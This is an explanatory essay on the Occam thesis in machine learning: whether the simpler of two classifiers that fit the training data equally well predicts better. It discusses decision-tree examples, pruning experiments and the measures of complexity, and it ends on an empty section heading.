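# The Occam thesis for classifiers: when the simpler of two equally fitting classifiers predicts better

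## What does the Occam thesis claim?

In machine learning, computers derive rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The Occam thesis says, roughly, that if two such rules fit the examples equally well, the simpler one tends to do better on new cases. It is named after William of Occam, a fourteenth-century philosopher who held that one should not assume plurality without necessity. That maxim, Occam's razor, was at first about what exists. Later writers turned it into advice about choosing between theories. The computer scientist Geoffrey Webb (2017) points out in *Occam's Razor* that such advice is an imperative, so it is neither true nor false. The Occam thesis is a factual claim which, if true, gives a reason to follow the advice, at least for people who want accurate predictions.

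### Many classifiers fit the same data

A classifier is a rule that assigns every possible object to one of a fixed set of classes, based on the object's attributes. It might label an email "spam" or "not spam" from its words, or assign a patient a diagnosis from their symptoms. A learning program produces a classifier from a training set, a collection of objects whose classes are already recorded. Success on those objects is weak evidence that a classifier is good, because a program can get them all right by memorising them, as Pedro Domingos (2012) observes in *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning*. He says the real test is how well the classifier does on objects outside the training set.

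*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The training set is fourteen Saturday mornings, each described by four attributes: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and wind (yes or no). The class is whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. Nine mornings are suitable and five are unsuitable.

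A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of questions, each about a single attribute. Each answer leads down a branch to either another question or a leaf that names a class. Quinlan's program ID3 picks the question whose answer most reduces uncertainty about the class. For these mornings, it asks about outlook first, with a gain of 0.246 bits, compared with 0.151 for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature. The finished tree has only three questions and classifies all fourteen mornings correctly. It classifies overcast mornings as suitable, and uses humidity to classify sunny ones and wind to classify rainy ones.

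The tree can be made bigger by replacing the overcast leaf with a question about temperature and putting a question about wind on its "cool" branch. Every new leaf is "suitable" except the one for overcast, cool, windless mornings. Counting both questions and leaves, the tree grows from eight nodes to thirteen.

| Kind of morning | Training mornings | Smaller tree | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|
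| Sunny, high humidity | 3 unsuitable | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Sunny, normal humidity | 2 suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Rain, windy | 2 unsuitable | unsuitable | unsuitable |
| Rain, no wind | 3 suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Overcast, hot or mild | 3 suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Overcast, cool, windy | 1 suitable | suitable | suitable |
| Overcast, cool, no wind | none | suitable | unsuitable |

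Since no training morning falls in the last row, the larger tree's extra questions cause no errors on the training set. Quinlan describes such a morning (overcast, cool, normal humidity, no wind) as an object outside the training set. The smaller tree classes it as suitable and the larger one as unsuitable. Both trees classify all fourteen training mornings correctly, but one of them is wrong about this one.

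Many classifiers besides this pair fit the training set. The four attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different mornings, and the training set settles fourteen of them. Each of the other 22 can go either way, so 2²², or just over four million, classifiers agree with all the data. Exactly half of them classify any given unseen morning as "suitable". In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied the 128 possible objects with seven yes-or-no attributes and used 64 of them for training. About 2 × 10¹⁹ classifiers fit those 64 perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these classifiers at random did no better than chance on the remaining 64 objects.

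So a learner that beats chance has to favour some of the classifiers that fit the training data over others. Whatever makes it do so is its inductive bias. A preference for small trees is one such bias, and the assumption that similar objects usually belong to the same class is another. The dispute over the Occam thesis is about whether the preference for small trees deserves its popularity.

### From Quinlan's trees to Webb's thesis

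Quinlan compared the three-question tree with a more elaborate one that also classified every training morning correctly, and thought the elaborate one suspect as an explanation of the data. It seemed sensible to him to prefer the simpler of two correct trees, because it is "more likely to capture structure inherent in the problem" and "would therefore be expected to classify correctly more objects outside the training set".

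There are two steps here. Simplicity is a sign that the tree has caught on to something real, and what is real carries over to new mornings. The second step is hard to quarrel with, and nearly all the later argument concerns the first. Quinlan presented it as common sense, with a footnote to mathematical work, some of it by Judea Pearl and some by Quinlan, that derives upper bounds on a classifier's expected error. Those bounds rise with complexity. (A ceiling on the error can of course rise without the error rising too.)

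A year later Anselm Blumer and three colleagues, in *Occam's razor* (1987), took the idea beyond trees. Their theorem is about efficient learning, but the underlying goal is to find the simplest hypothesis (here, much the same as a classifier) consistent with the data, in the expectation that it will do well on further observations from the same source. This is close to Quinlan's claim, but Quinlan compared two trees and favoured the smaller, while Blumer and colleagues expected only that the simplest hypothesis would do well, which is compatible with a larger one doing better.

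The Occam thesis claims that, of "two plausible classifiers that perform identically on the training set", the simpler "is expected to classify correctly more objects outside the training set". Webb stated it in 1996 in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, complaining that there was no widely accepted account of how to apply the razor in classification or what advantage to expect from it. Webb considered the statements of Quinlan and of Blumer and colleagues the closest to such an account, and generalised Quinlan's to form the thesis. Webb named the thesis in order to argue against it, and the same paper reports an experiment in which enlarged decision trees predicted better on average than the originals.

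Webb's wording is broader than Quinlan's because it covers classifiers of any sort and does not require a perfect training score. By the 1990s many learning programs tolerated a few mistakes on the training set, so a thesis restricted to classifiers that made none would not have applied to much of what they produced.

### What the wording commits one to

Webb calls a classifier "simpler" if its written form is smaller. For a decision tree, this roughly means having fewer nodes. Other kinds of simplicity exist, but learning programs are commonly designed to maximise this one.

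"Plausible" is the vaguest word in the thesis, and Webb gives no definition alongside it, but the thesis needs the word, as the larger weather tree shows. All four overcast mornings in the training set were suitable, as were three of the four cool ones and six of the eight windless ones. No recorded morning contradicts the leaf that marks overcast, cool, windless mornings as unsuitable, but nothing in the data favours it either. Predicting better than such a tree would be a minor success for the smaller one, and if most large trees were like it, the thesis would be true but uninteresting. A fair test needs a larger classifier with some evidence for its extra parts, which Webb's experiment tried to provide. However, if a defender may call any successful complex classifier "implausible" after the fact, no result can count against the thesis.

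"Identically" has several possible meanings. Webb adopts the strictest, which requires both classifiers to give every training object the same class. Webb also mentions looser meanings that require only equal error rates, or error rates within some statistical confidence limit of each other. The two weather trees meet all of these definitions.

The word "expected" allows for exceptions. Webb is explicit that the simpler classifier need not predict better every time, only more often than not. If overcast, cool, windless mornings turned out to be unsuitable, the larger tree would have predicted better, but that would not refute the thesis. Domingos cites a more serious counterexample, boosting, a method that combines many classifiers and trains each new one to focus on the objects that earlier ones got wrong. Error on new objects can keep falling as the combination grows, even after the training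 error has reached zero. This counts against the view that simplicity always helps, but a tendency can have many exceptions.

Because the thesis describes a tendency, only a comparison of many pairs of classifiers across many tasks could count against it, and the result will depend on which tasks are included. Webb restricts the thesis to "real-world" tasks, which people set up because they think the attributes are related to the class. Webb accepts that no bias can outperform any other over all logically possible tasks.

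### Claims that are easy to mistake for it

In the late 1990s, Domingos distinguished two versions of Occam's razor used in machine learning, both quoted on the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery. Under the first, if two models have the same generalization error (the error rate on new cases from the same source), one should prefer the simpler model because simplicity is desirable in itself. Under the second, if two models have the same training error, one should prefer the simpler model because it is likely to have lower generalization error.

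The second razor is close to the Occam thesis, but it is phrased as advice and requires only equal training error, whereas Webb requires the two classifiers to give the same answer on every training object. The first razor applies only when two models are known to be equally accurate, so no discovery about accuracy could count against it. For example, a hospital may prefer the smaller of two equally accurate diagnostic trees because doctors can read it and spot a silly question in it, which is a good reason but doesn't support the thesis. Domingos accepts the first razor and rejects the second, writing that simplicity is a virtue in its own right, "not because of a hypothetical connection with accuracy".

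People also confuse the thesis with the advice to give up a little training accuracy for a simpler classifier. The usual argument for that advice is the risk of overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data so that accuracy on new objects falls. Domingos gives the example of a learner whose classifier is 100% accurate on the training data and 50% accurate on test data, when it could have produced one that is 75% accurate on both. Even if the second classifier is simpler, the example does not support the thesis, which applies only to classifiers that perform identically on the training set.

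Pruning, which removes branches from a finished tree, raises the same difficulty. Webb discusses experiments by Cullen Schaffer in which pruning lowered accuracy on the training data but sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy on new objects. Webb concedes that a defender of the thesis can explain the failures by saying that the loss of fit outweighed the gain from simplicity. I think that reply is fair, but it means the successes aren't clean evidence for the thesis either.

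A related practice is the one-standard-error method, which Sebastian Raschka describes in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). One finds the model with the best estimated performance, calculates the standard error of that estimate, and then accepts a simpler model whose performance is within one standard error of the best. Someone who thinks the Occam thesis is false could still follow this rule just because they like having simple models.

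The last confusion is between the simplicity of a single classifier and the capacity of the set it was chosen from, meaning the set's flexibility to fit arbitrary labels. Learning theory offers stronger guarantees when the set has low capacity. This is often presented as a proof of Occam's razor, but a single tree has no capacity of its own. Abu-Mostafa notes on a lecture slide in *Learning From Data* that when we think of simplicity we have one hypothesis in mind, while the proofs use the simplicity of the whole set.

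Suppose someone writes down ten enormous weather trees before looking at any data, and one of them then gets all fourteen mornings right. With only ten candidates, a perfect fit is impressive whatever the size of the trees, whereas a perfect fit found among four million candidates is not. The eight-node tree and the thirteen-node tree both belong to the set of all trees over the four attributes, so a guarantee that depends only on the capacity of that set cannot favour either. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends a preference for simple sets on these grounds but denies that the theory justifies a preference for simple individual classifiers.

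### Why it matters which classifier one picks

When two fitted classifiers have identical training scores, one way to choose between them is to compare them on objects of known class held back from training, though this leaves fewer objects to learn from. If the Occam thesis is true, the size of each classifier is extra evidence about its accuracy, and using it requires no held-back objects. If the thesis is false, the smaller classifier may still be easier to read, but it might be less accurate.

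Often a program chooses between the classifiers before a person sees them. C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3, stops adding tests to its tree once the tree accounts adequately for the training set. Webb points out that this can assign large regions without training objects to a class that has little evidence there, and that the Occam thesis is supposed to justify stopping at that point.

The question has also returned with neural networks, which often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. A prominent explanation is that training tends to produce the simplest of the many networks that fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual network, in the senses these accounts use, with accuracy on new objects. Without such a connection, showing that training tends to produce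 simple networks would not explain why they predict well.

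## What counts as equal training performance, and as winning more often than not?

According to the Occam thesis, if two classifiers "perform identically on the training set", the simpler one will tend to do better on other data. Identical performance and a tendency to do better can each be defined in several ways, and the definitions determine which experiments can test the thesis. Some well-known experiments on simplicity don't test its strictest version.

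### Three ways to perform identically

Suppose a training set contains ten objects, each belonging to one of two classes, and five classifiers do as follows on it.

| Classifier | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Objects 4 to 10 | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | all right | 10% |
| B | wrong | right | right | all right | 10% |
| C | right | wrong | right | all right | 10% |
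| D | wrong | wrong | right | all right | 20% |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | all right | 30% |

A and B give every object the same class, so they perform identically on the strict reading. They don't have to be correct, and both are wrong about object 1. (With three or more classes, two classifiers could both be wrong about an object and still fail the strict reading, by giving it different wrong classes.)

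A and C fail the strict reading because they disagree about objects 1 and 2, but they pass the equal-rate reading because each makes one mistake in ten. A and D fail both readings. They can still pass the within-limits reading, which allows a difference in error rates if it is small enough to be due to chance. The limit depends on the statistical test and the number of objects. If it is 15 percentage points here, A and D count as performing equally.

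The strict and equal-rate readings are equivalent when neither classifier makes any training errors, since both classifiers then give every object its recorded class. Quinlan compared only trees without training errors, so he didn't need to choose between the readings, but Webb needed to because he extended the claim to classifiers that make mistakes.

Webb chose the strict reading to make the results apply as widely as possible. Any pair that passes it also passes the looser ones, so nobody can dismiss a result by objecting that the two classifiers weren't equal. Under the strict reading, the classifiers can differ only on cases outside the training set, so if the larger one predicts better, a closer fit to the training data can't be the reason.

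The equal-rate reading gives up some of that protection. If the recorded class of object 1 is a clerical error, then A classifies that object correctly but is scored as wrong, while C reproduces the error and also misclassifies object 2. Their scores are equal, but they fit different recorded classes among the same ten objects, and this could affect their predictions whatever their sizes.

The within-limits reading causes more trouble because it isn't transitive. A performs identically to D, and D to E, but A and E are 20 points apart and do not perform identically. Someone could cut small branches off a large tree one at a time, so that each tree "performs identically" to the one before it, and end up with a tree that fits far worse than the original. These differences in fit also wouldn't cancel out over many such pairs, because the larger tree usually fits better.

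Schaffer's *Overfitting Avoidance as Bias* (1993) explains why an insignificant difference in fit is still a difference. If a full tree beats its pruned version on the training set by a margin that chance could explain, it would not be surprising if the pruned tree did just as well on new cases, or if the full tree stayed ahead.

A defender of the thesis could still say that simplicity helps across the wider range of pairs that the looser readings allow, even if it doesn't help among strictly matched pairs. This is logically possible, but the advantage would then come from pairs that may differ in fit, so it would be hard to attribute to simplicity.

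### Objects outside the training set

There are two common ways to measure a classifier's accuracy on new objects. Off-training-set accuracy is the share it gets right among objects not in the training set. Most of learning theory instead uses accuracy on fresh draws, which come from the same source as the training data and may repeat training objects. Webb's phrase "outside the training set" suggests off-training-set accuracy.

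If *p* is the probability that a fresh draw repeats a training object, then

accuracy on fresh draws = *p* × accuracy on repeats + (1 − *p*) × off-training-set accuracy.

Two classifiers that agree on every training object are equally accurate on fresh draws that repeat a training object. If a fresh draw is a repeat with probability *p*, the accuracy gap between the classifiers on fresh draws is (1 − *p*) times the gap on unseen objects. So if *p* is less than 1, whichever classifier is ahead on one measure is also ahead on the other.

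The two weather trees, for example, disagree about two of the 36 possible mornings, neither of which is in the training set. Suppose all mornings are equally likely and the smaller tree is right about both. Its accuracy is then higher by 2/22, or 9.1 percentage points, on the unseen mornings, and by 2/36, or 5.6 points, on fresh draws from all 36. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used both measures on trees that fit their training data perfectly. Error rates were much lower on fresh draws but varied with tree size in the same basic way.

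If two classifiers don't agree on the training objects, the one that does better on fresh draws overall can do worse on unseen objects. Suppose one classifier gets 95% of repeats (fresh draws of training objects) and 70% of unseen objects right, while another gets 90% and 72%. If half of all fresh draws are repeats, the first scores 82.5% overall and the second 81%.

In many applications the choice of measure hardly matters. *Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues) proves that the two scores of any classifier differ by at most *p*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) shows that the expected difference is at most *n*/2^*m* for *n* training objects with *m* yes-or-no attributes, when every combination of attributes is equally likely. For 40 attributes and a million training objects, that is about one in a million.

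Repeats are more common when there are few attributes with few values each. The number of repeats also varies a lot between real data sets. Roos and colleagues counted 236 repeated cases among the 699 in one breast cancer data set, and none among the 4,177 in an abalone data set.

People disagree about which measure better reflects what we want from a learner. David Wolpert, who introduced the off-training-set measure, considers it more natural. Baxter (2019), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objects that it is not what people normally mean by generalization error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that there can still be something to learn about objects already in the training set. For example, two patients with the same recorded symptoms may have different diseases, so knowing one patient's diagnosis doesn't determine the other's. The dispute can't change which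 classifier wins in a strictly matched pair, but it does matter for pruning.

### Pruned trees and one-attribute rules

Webb's review of earlier evidence includes Schaffer's pruning experiments, which seem to contradict the thesis, and a study by Robert Holte, which seems to support it. Both studies compare classifiers whose training performance differs.

In Schaffer's 1993 experiments, objects had five yes-or-no attributes, so there were 32 possible objects. Each training set consisted of 50 random draws, and in the basic version each recorded class had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. One strategy grew a large tree and kept it. The other could prune the tree, using cross-validation to determine how much to prune. Cross-validation means repeatedly holding back part of the training data and testing on it. Schaffer ran 25 trials for each task and compared the strategies on the trials where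 their trees differed in accuracy.

When the true class depended on a single attribute, the pruning strategy won all 18 trials in which the trees differed, with an average accuracy of 90% against 82.4%. Schaffer then used a parity task, in which the class depends on whether an odd number of attributes are "yes". The unpruned tree won all five trials in which the trees differed, averaging 64.5% against 59.5%. To check whether parity was a special case, Schaffer also drew the true relationship at random from all possible ones. Over six levels of noise, the unpruned trees won 53 of the 60 trials in which the trees differed.

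Schaffer concluded that pruning is a bias that suits some tasks and not others, whereas many researchers had considered it a general statistical improvement. In a follow-up published before the original, *Sparse Data and the Effect of Overfitting Avoidance in Decision Tree Induction*, Schaffer (1992) identified the amount of training data relative to the complexity of the true relationship as one factor in whether pruning helps. Wolpert (1993) proved Schaffer's contentions valid in *On Overfitting Avoidance as Bias*, but advised caution in interpreting some of the experiments.

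These are good experiments on pruning, but they don't isolate simplicity, because the pruned trees also fit the training set less well. Schaffer's scoring makes the problem worse, because it measured accuracy on fresh draws from the same 32 equally likely objects used for training. A training set of 50 draws includes about four-fifths of those objects on average, so roughly four-fifths of each score came from objects the learner had already seen.

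The problem is worse when relationships are drawn at random, because each object's true class is then effectively a separate coin flip, and no tree can be expected to beat chance on an unseen object. The unpruned trees' expected advantage came entirely from objects in the training set, where the two strictly matched classifiers of Webb's thesis would have given identical answers.

*Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* (Holte, 1993) compared rules that use only one attribute with decision trees from C4, a successor to Quinlan's ID3. For each of 16 data sets, Holte trained both methods on a random two-thirds of the objects, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 such splits.

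The one-attribute rules were on average 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's trees. Two data sets account for much of that gap. The rules scored 67.6% on a chess data set, compared with 99.2% for the trees, and 81.0% on a soybean data set, compared with 97.5%. On the other 14 data sets, the average gap was 3.1 points. The longest path through a C4 tree had 6.6 questions on average, although classifying an object typically took only 2.3.

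These crude rules came strikingly close to the trees in accuracy. Holte took this as a reason to start with simple classifiers and add complexity only where it improves accuracy enough. But it is odd evidence for the claim that simpler classifiers predict *better*, because the trees had the higher average on all 16 data sets.

The rules could also fit poorly. When Holte trained and tested the rule learner on the whole chess data set, its best rule was right only 68.3% of the time. Such a rule could hardly match the training performance of a tree that gets 99.2% of held-out positions right. Holte's results show that much simpler classifiers are often almost as accurate, but the Occam thesis applies only when the simpler classifier fits the training data as well as the more complex one.

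Two kinds of experiment meet the strict standard. Murphy and Pazzani compared trees that all classify their training sets perfectly, and Webb compared each tree with an enlarged version that classifies every training object the same way.

### Which pairs, and which tasks

Even with strictly matched classifiers, "more often than not" means little until one specifies which pairs to count. Murphy and Pazzani distinguish the probability that the smaller of any two consistent trees of different sizes is more accurate from the probability that the smallest consistent tree is more accurate than a larger one.

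Preferring the smaller of two trees can win more often than not, even when the smallest tree of all is less accurate than most of the others. Suppose that exactly four trees fit some data perfectly and that, from smallest to largest, they classify 70%, 80%, 75% and 60% of unseen objects correctly. The smaller tree is more accurate in four of the six possible pairs, but the smallest of all beats only the largest. Someone who kept choosing the smaller tree until none smaller remained would end up with the second-worst of the four.

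Webb raises the opposite worry about an earlier study that seemed to count against the thesis. Choosing the simpler of any two classifiers might not maximise accuracy, even if choosing the simplest of all available classifiers would.

Another drawback of counting random pairs is that most of the trees are large. In one of Murphy and Pazzani's experiments, there were on average about 12 consistent trees with five questions and about 5,000 with thirteen. A random pair will usually consist of two large trees that no sensible learner would produce. The smallest consistent tree is not a realistic candidate either, because finding it takes too long on large data sets and learning programs don't try.

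One can instead count pairs that a learner might produce, such as a tree from C4.5 and a version with extra branches that there is some reason in the data to add. Webb's word "plausible" seems to support this choice. But whether the simpler tree wins then depends on how well the experimenter chooses the extra branches. A win for the larger trees shows that at least one systematic way of adding complexity helps, but not how typical it is.

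The choice of tasks matters just as much. On Schaffer's single-attribute task, pruning won every trial in which the pruned and unpruned trees differed, and on parity it lost every such trial. A combined tally could therefore favour either side, depending on how many tasks of each kind it included. How one describes the objects can matter too. When Schaffer kept the single-attribute relationship but recoded the 32 objects at random in each trial, and raised the noise to a one-in-five chance of a false class, the unpruned trees won all seven trials that differed.

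Webb confines the thesis to real-world tasks, which researchers usually represent with public data sets. Schaffer warned that many of the popular ones reflect very simple relationships and that later users might not stick to similar problems. Holte examined where the 16 data sets came from and judged that at least nine probably represent naturally arising problems, but acknowledged that the collection left out what were then hard problems, such as predicting protein structure. A tally over such a collection is good evidence about similar tasks but weaker evidence about others.

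### Winning often and winning by a lot

The thesis uses the word "expected", which Webb explains as "more frequently than not". The two aren't the same if "expected" refers to an average.

If the simpler classifier wins seven pairs out of ten by one percentage point each and loses the other three by five points each, it wins more often than not. But it gains seven points in total and loses fifteen, so on average it is 0.8 points less accurate than the more complex one.

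Schaffer's experiments include a mild case of this. In one of them, random errors sometimes reversed all of an object's attribute values at once. The pruning strategy produced the better tree in eight of the 15 trials where the two strategies' results differed, yet its average accuracy in those trials was 57.4%, against 58.6% for the unpruned trees. Eight to seven is nearly a tie, and the trees were not strictly matched, so the case shows only that a strategy can win more often and still have lower average accuracy.

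Strictly matched pairs could also have lopsided margins. A tree with one needless question may make only a few extra mistakes, whereas a tree that lacks an important question can be wrong about a whole region of objects missing from the training set. If that is common, simpler trees could win most comparisons and still predict worse on average. Only experiments can settle whether it is common.

In Schaffer's parity experiment, the two strategies were equally accurate in 20 of the 25 trials, and the unpruned tree won the other five. It therefore won "more often than not" only if one leaves out the ties, as Schaffer did.

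Someone betting on which of two classifiers is better needs to know how often the simpler one wins. A hospital group that will use hundreds of classifiers, and needs to limit its total number of wrong diagnoses, should care more about the average margin. For strictly matched pairs, scoring on fresh draws instead of unseen objects changes the average margin but not the number of wins, because fresh draws can repeat training objects, and these repeats shrink the margin more on some tasks than on others.

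## Which of two classifiers is the simpler one?

The two weather trees are easy to rank because one extends the other. Most pairs are harder to rank. If we compare a tree with a neural network, or two trees that begin with different questions, the ranking depends on what we count. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, observe that machine learning has no canonical measure of complexity that works for every kind of model.

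### The measures in use

| Measure | What one counts | Can two forms of the same classifier score differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree size | nodes or leaves | yes |
| Parameters | adjustable numbers in the formula | yes |
| Description length | bits needed to state the classifier in a chosen code | yes, unless one takes the shortest form |
| Kolmogorov complexity | bits in the shortest program that computes the classifier | no |
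| Smoothness | how often or how abruptly the output changes as the attributes change | no, if the output is just the class |
| Weight norm | overall size of a neural network's parameters (its weights), such as the sum of their squares | yes |

Even for decision trees, which of two is simpler can depend on whether we count questions, leaves or nodes. A tree with a single four-way question has four leaves, while a tree with two yes-or-no questions has three. The first tree has fewer questions, the second has fewer leaves, and both have five nodes.

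Description length applies most widely, because one can write out both a tree and a network in bits. The code is usually one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. At most 2^*k* classifiers can then have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out. Simple classifiers are therefore few, so a set of them tends to have low capacity. Parameter count is a special case, because a network's description length is proportional to its number of parameters if each parameter takes the same number of bits.

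Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that covers trees, networks and several other models. For a decision tree, it reduces to the share of pairs of training objects that land in different leaves. That is 77 of the 91 pairs of mornings for the smaller weather tree and 82 for the larger. But the measure does not depend on which class each leaf assigns, so a finely divided tree that puts every object in the same class still gets a high score. This is deliberate, because Allerbo and Schön want to measure how freely a model can fit data. They stress that a complex model can still produce a simple function, and the Occam thesis compares the functions.

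### One parameter can store any number of labels

Suppose each object is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the training set has three of them: 0.1 is positive, 0.01 is negative and 0.001 is positive. Two classifiers that fit are:

- *x* is negative between 0.005 and 0.05, and positive elsewhere.
- *x* is positive if sin(101π*x*) is above zero, and negative otherwise.

The interval classifier has two parameters, the ends of the interval. The sine classifier has one, the number 101π that multiplies *x*, so it is simpler by parameter count. But between 0 and 1 it switches class 100 times, while the interval classifier switches twice, so the interval classifier is simpler by smoothness. The choice of measure matters because the two classifiers agree on the whole training set but disagree about roughly half of the other numbers.

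The sine classifier belongs to a family that Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, credits to E. Levin and J. S. Denker. Its members differ only in the number α in sin(α*x*). If the objects are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, some member of the family fits them whatever their labels are. One sets

α = π × (1 + the sum of 10^*i* over every negative object *i*).

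In the example only object 2 is negative, so α is π × (1 + 100), or 101π. If there were a fourth object, 0.0001, and it were also negative, α would be 10,101π.

LORIA's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* proves this by examining what each term adds to α*x* at object *j*. Terms for later objects add whole multiples of 2π, which don't affect the sine. Object *j*'s own term, present only if the object is negative, adds π, which makes the sine negative. The remaining terms add up to less than a quarter of π, too little to change the sign. In effect, the decimal digits of α/π record the labels. For instance, the hundreds digit is 1 if object 2 is negative.

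The family can fit any labels on a set of any size if the points are suitably chosen, so having few parameters does not guarantee low capacity. It can't do this for every set of points. Burges shows that no α makes the points 1, 2 and 4 positive and 3 negative.

Unlike the parameter count, description length depends on how precisely α must be specified. Writing α down takes about one decimal digit, or 3.3 bits, for each object. If the parameter had only 32 bits, the family would have at most 2³² members, too few to produce all 2³³ labellings of 33 objects.

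### The same classifier at two lengths

Webb gives two rules for classifying people by age. The first classifies a person as positive if their age is between 20 and 40, and the second does so if their age is between 20 and 30 or between 30 and 40. The second rule is longer, but the two are always equally accurate because they give everyone the same class. Webb concludes that predicting a classifier's accuracy from the length of its text looks absurd at face value.

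Weight norm has the same problem. In many neural networks, multiplying the weight going into a unit by ten and dividing the weight coming out by ten leaves every output unchanged. If both weights start at 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) criticizes measures of this kind as sensitive to reparameterization and proposes measuring the function the network computes instead.

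A defender of the thesis can give a similar response for rules and trees. In *A Syntactic Justification for Occam's razor*, Woodward, Evans and Dempster distinguish the size of a program from the complexity of the function it computes, which they define as the size of the smallest program that computes that function. According to Sterkenburg, Judea Pearl defined complexity in much the same way in 1978. On this definition, Webb's two rules are equally complex, since both get the length of the shorter one, and the thesis makes no prediction about them.

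This definition is an improvement because anyone can pad a rule indefinitely without changing what it does, and a thesis about classifiers should not depend on padding. But it makes size harder to measure. The node count a program reports for a tree is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest equivalent tree, so an experimenter has to check that the extra nodes change the tree's predictions. The definition also leaves a larger problem unsolved, because a program or rule is the shortest only relative to some language.

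### A change of attributes can reverse the order

In 1963 the philosopher Mario Bunge objected, in Webb's summary, that a theory's complexity depends entirely on the language used to express it, and that it seems indefensible to let the theory's acceptability depend on the choice of language. Webb adds that even if the world is simple, it need not have a short description in an arbitrary language.

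For example, suppose a firm wants to predict which of its sales will go through. Every buyer and seller speaks either French or German, but not both, and the firm records which language each speaks. So far all its sellers have spoken French. Sales to French-speaking buyers have gone through, and sales to German-speaking buyers have failed. Classifier F predicts success if the buyer speaks French. Classifier S predicts success if the buyer and seller speak the same language.

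| Buyer | Seller | Same language? | In the training set? | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | yes | yes | success | success |
| German | French | no | yes | failure | failure |
| French | German | no | no | success | failure |
| German | German | yes | no | failure | success |

F and S classify every sale in the training set the same way and every sale by a German-speaking seller differently. F is much simpler when measured by tree size. Its tree needs one test and two leaves, or three nodes. The tree for S must test the buyer's language and then, on each branch, the seller's, which takes seven nodes.

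Suppose the firm had instead recorded the seller's language and whether the two languages match. This is the same information, since either pair of attributes determines the other. But now S needs only three nodes, while F needs seven, because the tree must test both attributes to determine whether the buyer speaks French. The thesis would favour F under the first set of attributes and S under the second, although the sales and both classifiers are the same. Using the shortest equivalent tree for each classifier doesn't resolve this, because all four trees are already as short as possible.

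Smoothness similarly depends on the choice of scale. Webb asks why 16 must be closer to 2 than to 64, when on a logarithmic scale it is closer to 64. A function whose graph is a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

One reply is that people don't choose attributes at random. A firm that suspected a shared language mattered would probably record it as an attribute. Such choices may well make short classifiers accurate in practice, but their accuracy then comes partly from the choice of attributes. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of description language as part of the inductive bias.

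Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, do not see the dependence on language as a problem. They argue that whether a program can learn a set of functions efficiently may depend on how it represents them, so a useful notion of simplicity should depend on representation too. This is a good answer to the charge that such a notion is meaningless, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether F or S is simpler before settling on the attributes.

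### Kolmogorov complexity and its constant

Kolmogorov complexity allows any computer program as a description, so it doesn't favour trees over formulas. It still requires a choice of programming language, or equivalently of a universal machine U, which can run any program. If there are finitely many objects, we can write a classifier as a string *x* that lists the class of each object in turn. *K*_U(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print *x*.

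The defence against the objection from language is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V of the standard kind, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|*K*_U(*x*) − *K*_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the programming languages LISP and Python. If a short Python program prints a string, attaching it to a Python interpreter written in LISP gives a LISP program that prints the same string. The LISP program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the string. The same works in the other direction, so *c* need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

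The theorem limits how much a single string's score can change between machines, but the thesis depends on which of two strings has the lower score. If A is simpler than B on machine U, switching to machine V might raise A's score by as much as *c* bits and lower B's by as much as *c*. A is certain to remain simpler only if the original gap is more than 2*c*. If A takes 300 bits on U, B takes 340, and *c* is 200, the theorem allows A to take as many as 500 bits on V and B as few as 140.

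*Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's hope that estimates from reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A constant *c* in the hundreds would be small enough for his own example, the text of *War and Peace*, but too large for comparing the weather trees. Listing the classes of the 36 possible mornings, at one bit each, specifies any weather classifier. Two such classifiers can therefore hardly differ in complexity by much more than 36 bits, which is far less than *c*.

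*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a language that works just like an existing one, except that a certain very short program triggers a long program of the designer's choice. Whatever the long program prints therefore counts as simple. The paper also describes a universal machine that rarely prints strings of zeros, which would make a row of zeros complex. Both machines satisfy the theorem. Excluding them requires a definition of a reasonable language, which the theorem does not provide.

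The invariance theorem settles some comparisons. If a training set has a million objects with random labels, almost any classifier that fits them needs about a million bits, and no reasonable change of language will reduce that to the length of a short rule. But the thesis would be most useful for choosing between classifiers that fit the same data and differ by a few branches, and their lengths are close enough that a change of language could reverse which one is shorter.

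Even on a fixed machine, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Kolpakov (2025) therefore replaces it with a computable measure in *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions*. There are many such measures, so the experimenter again has to choose one.

### What a testable version must specify

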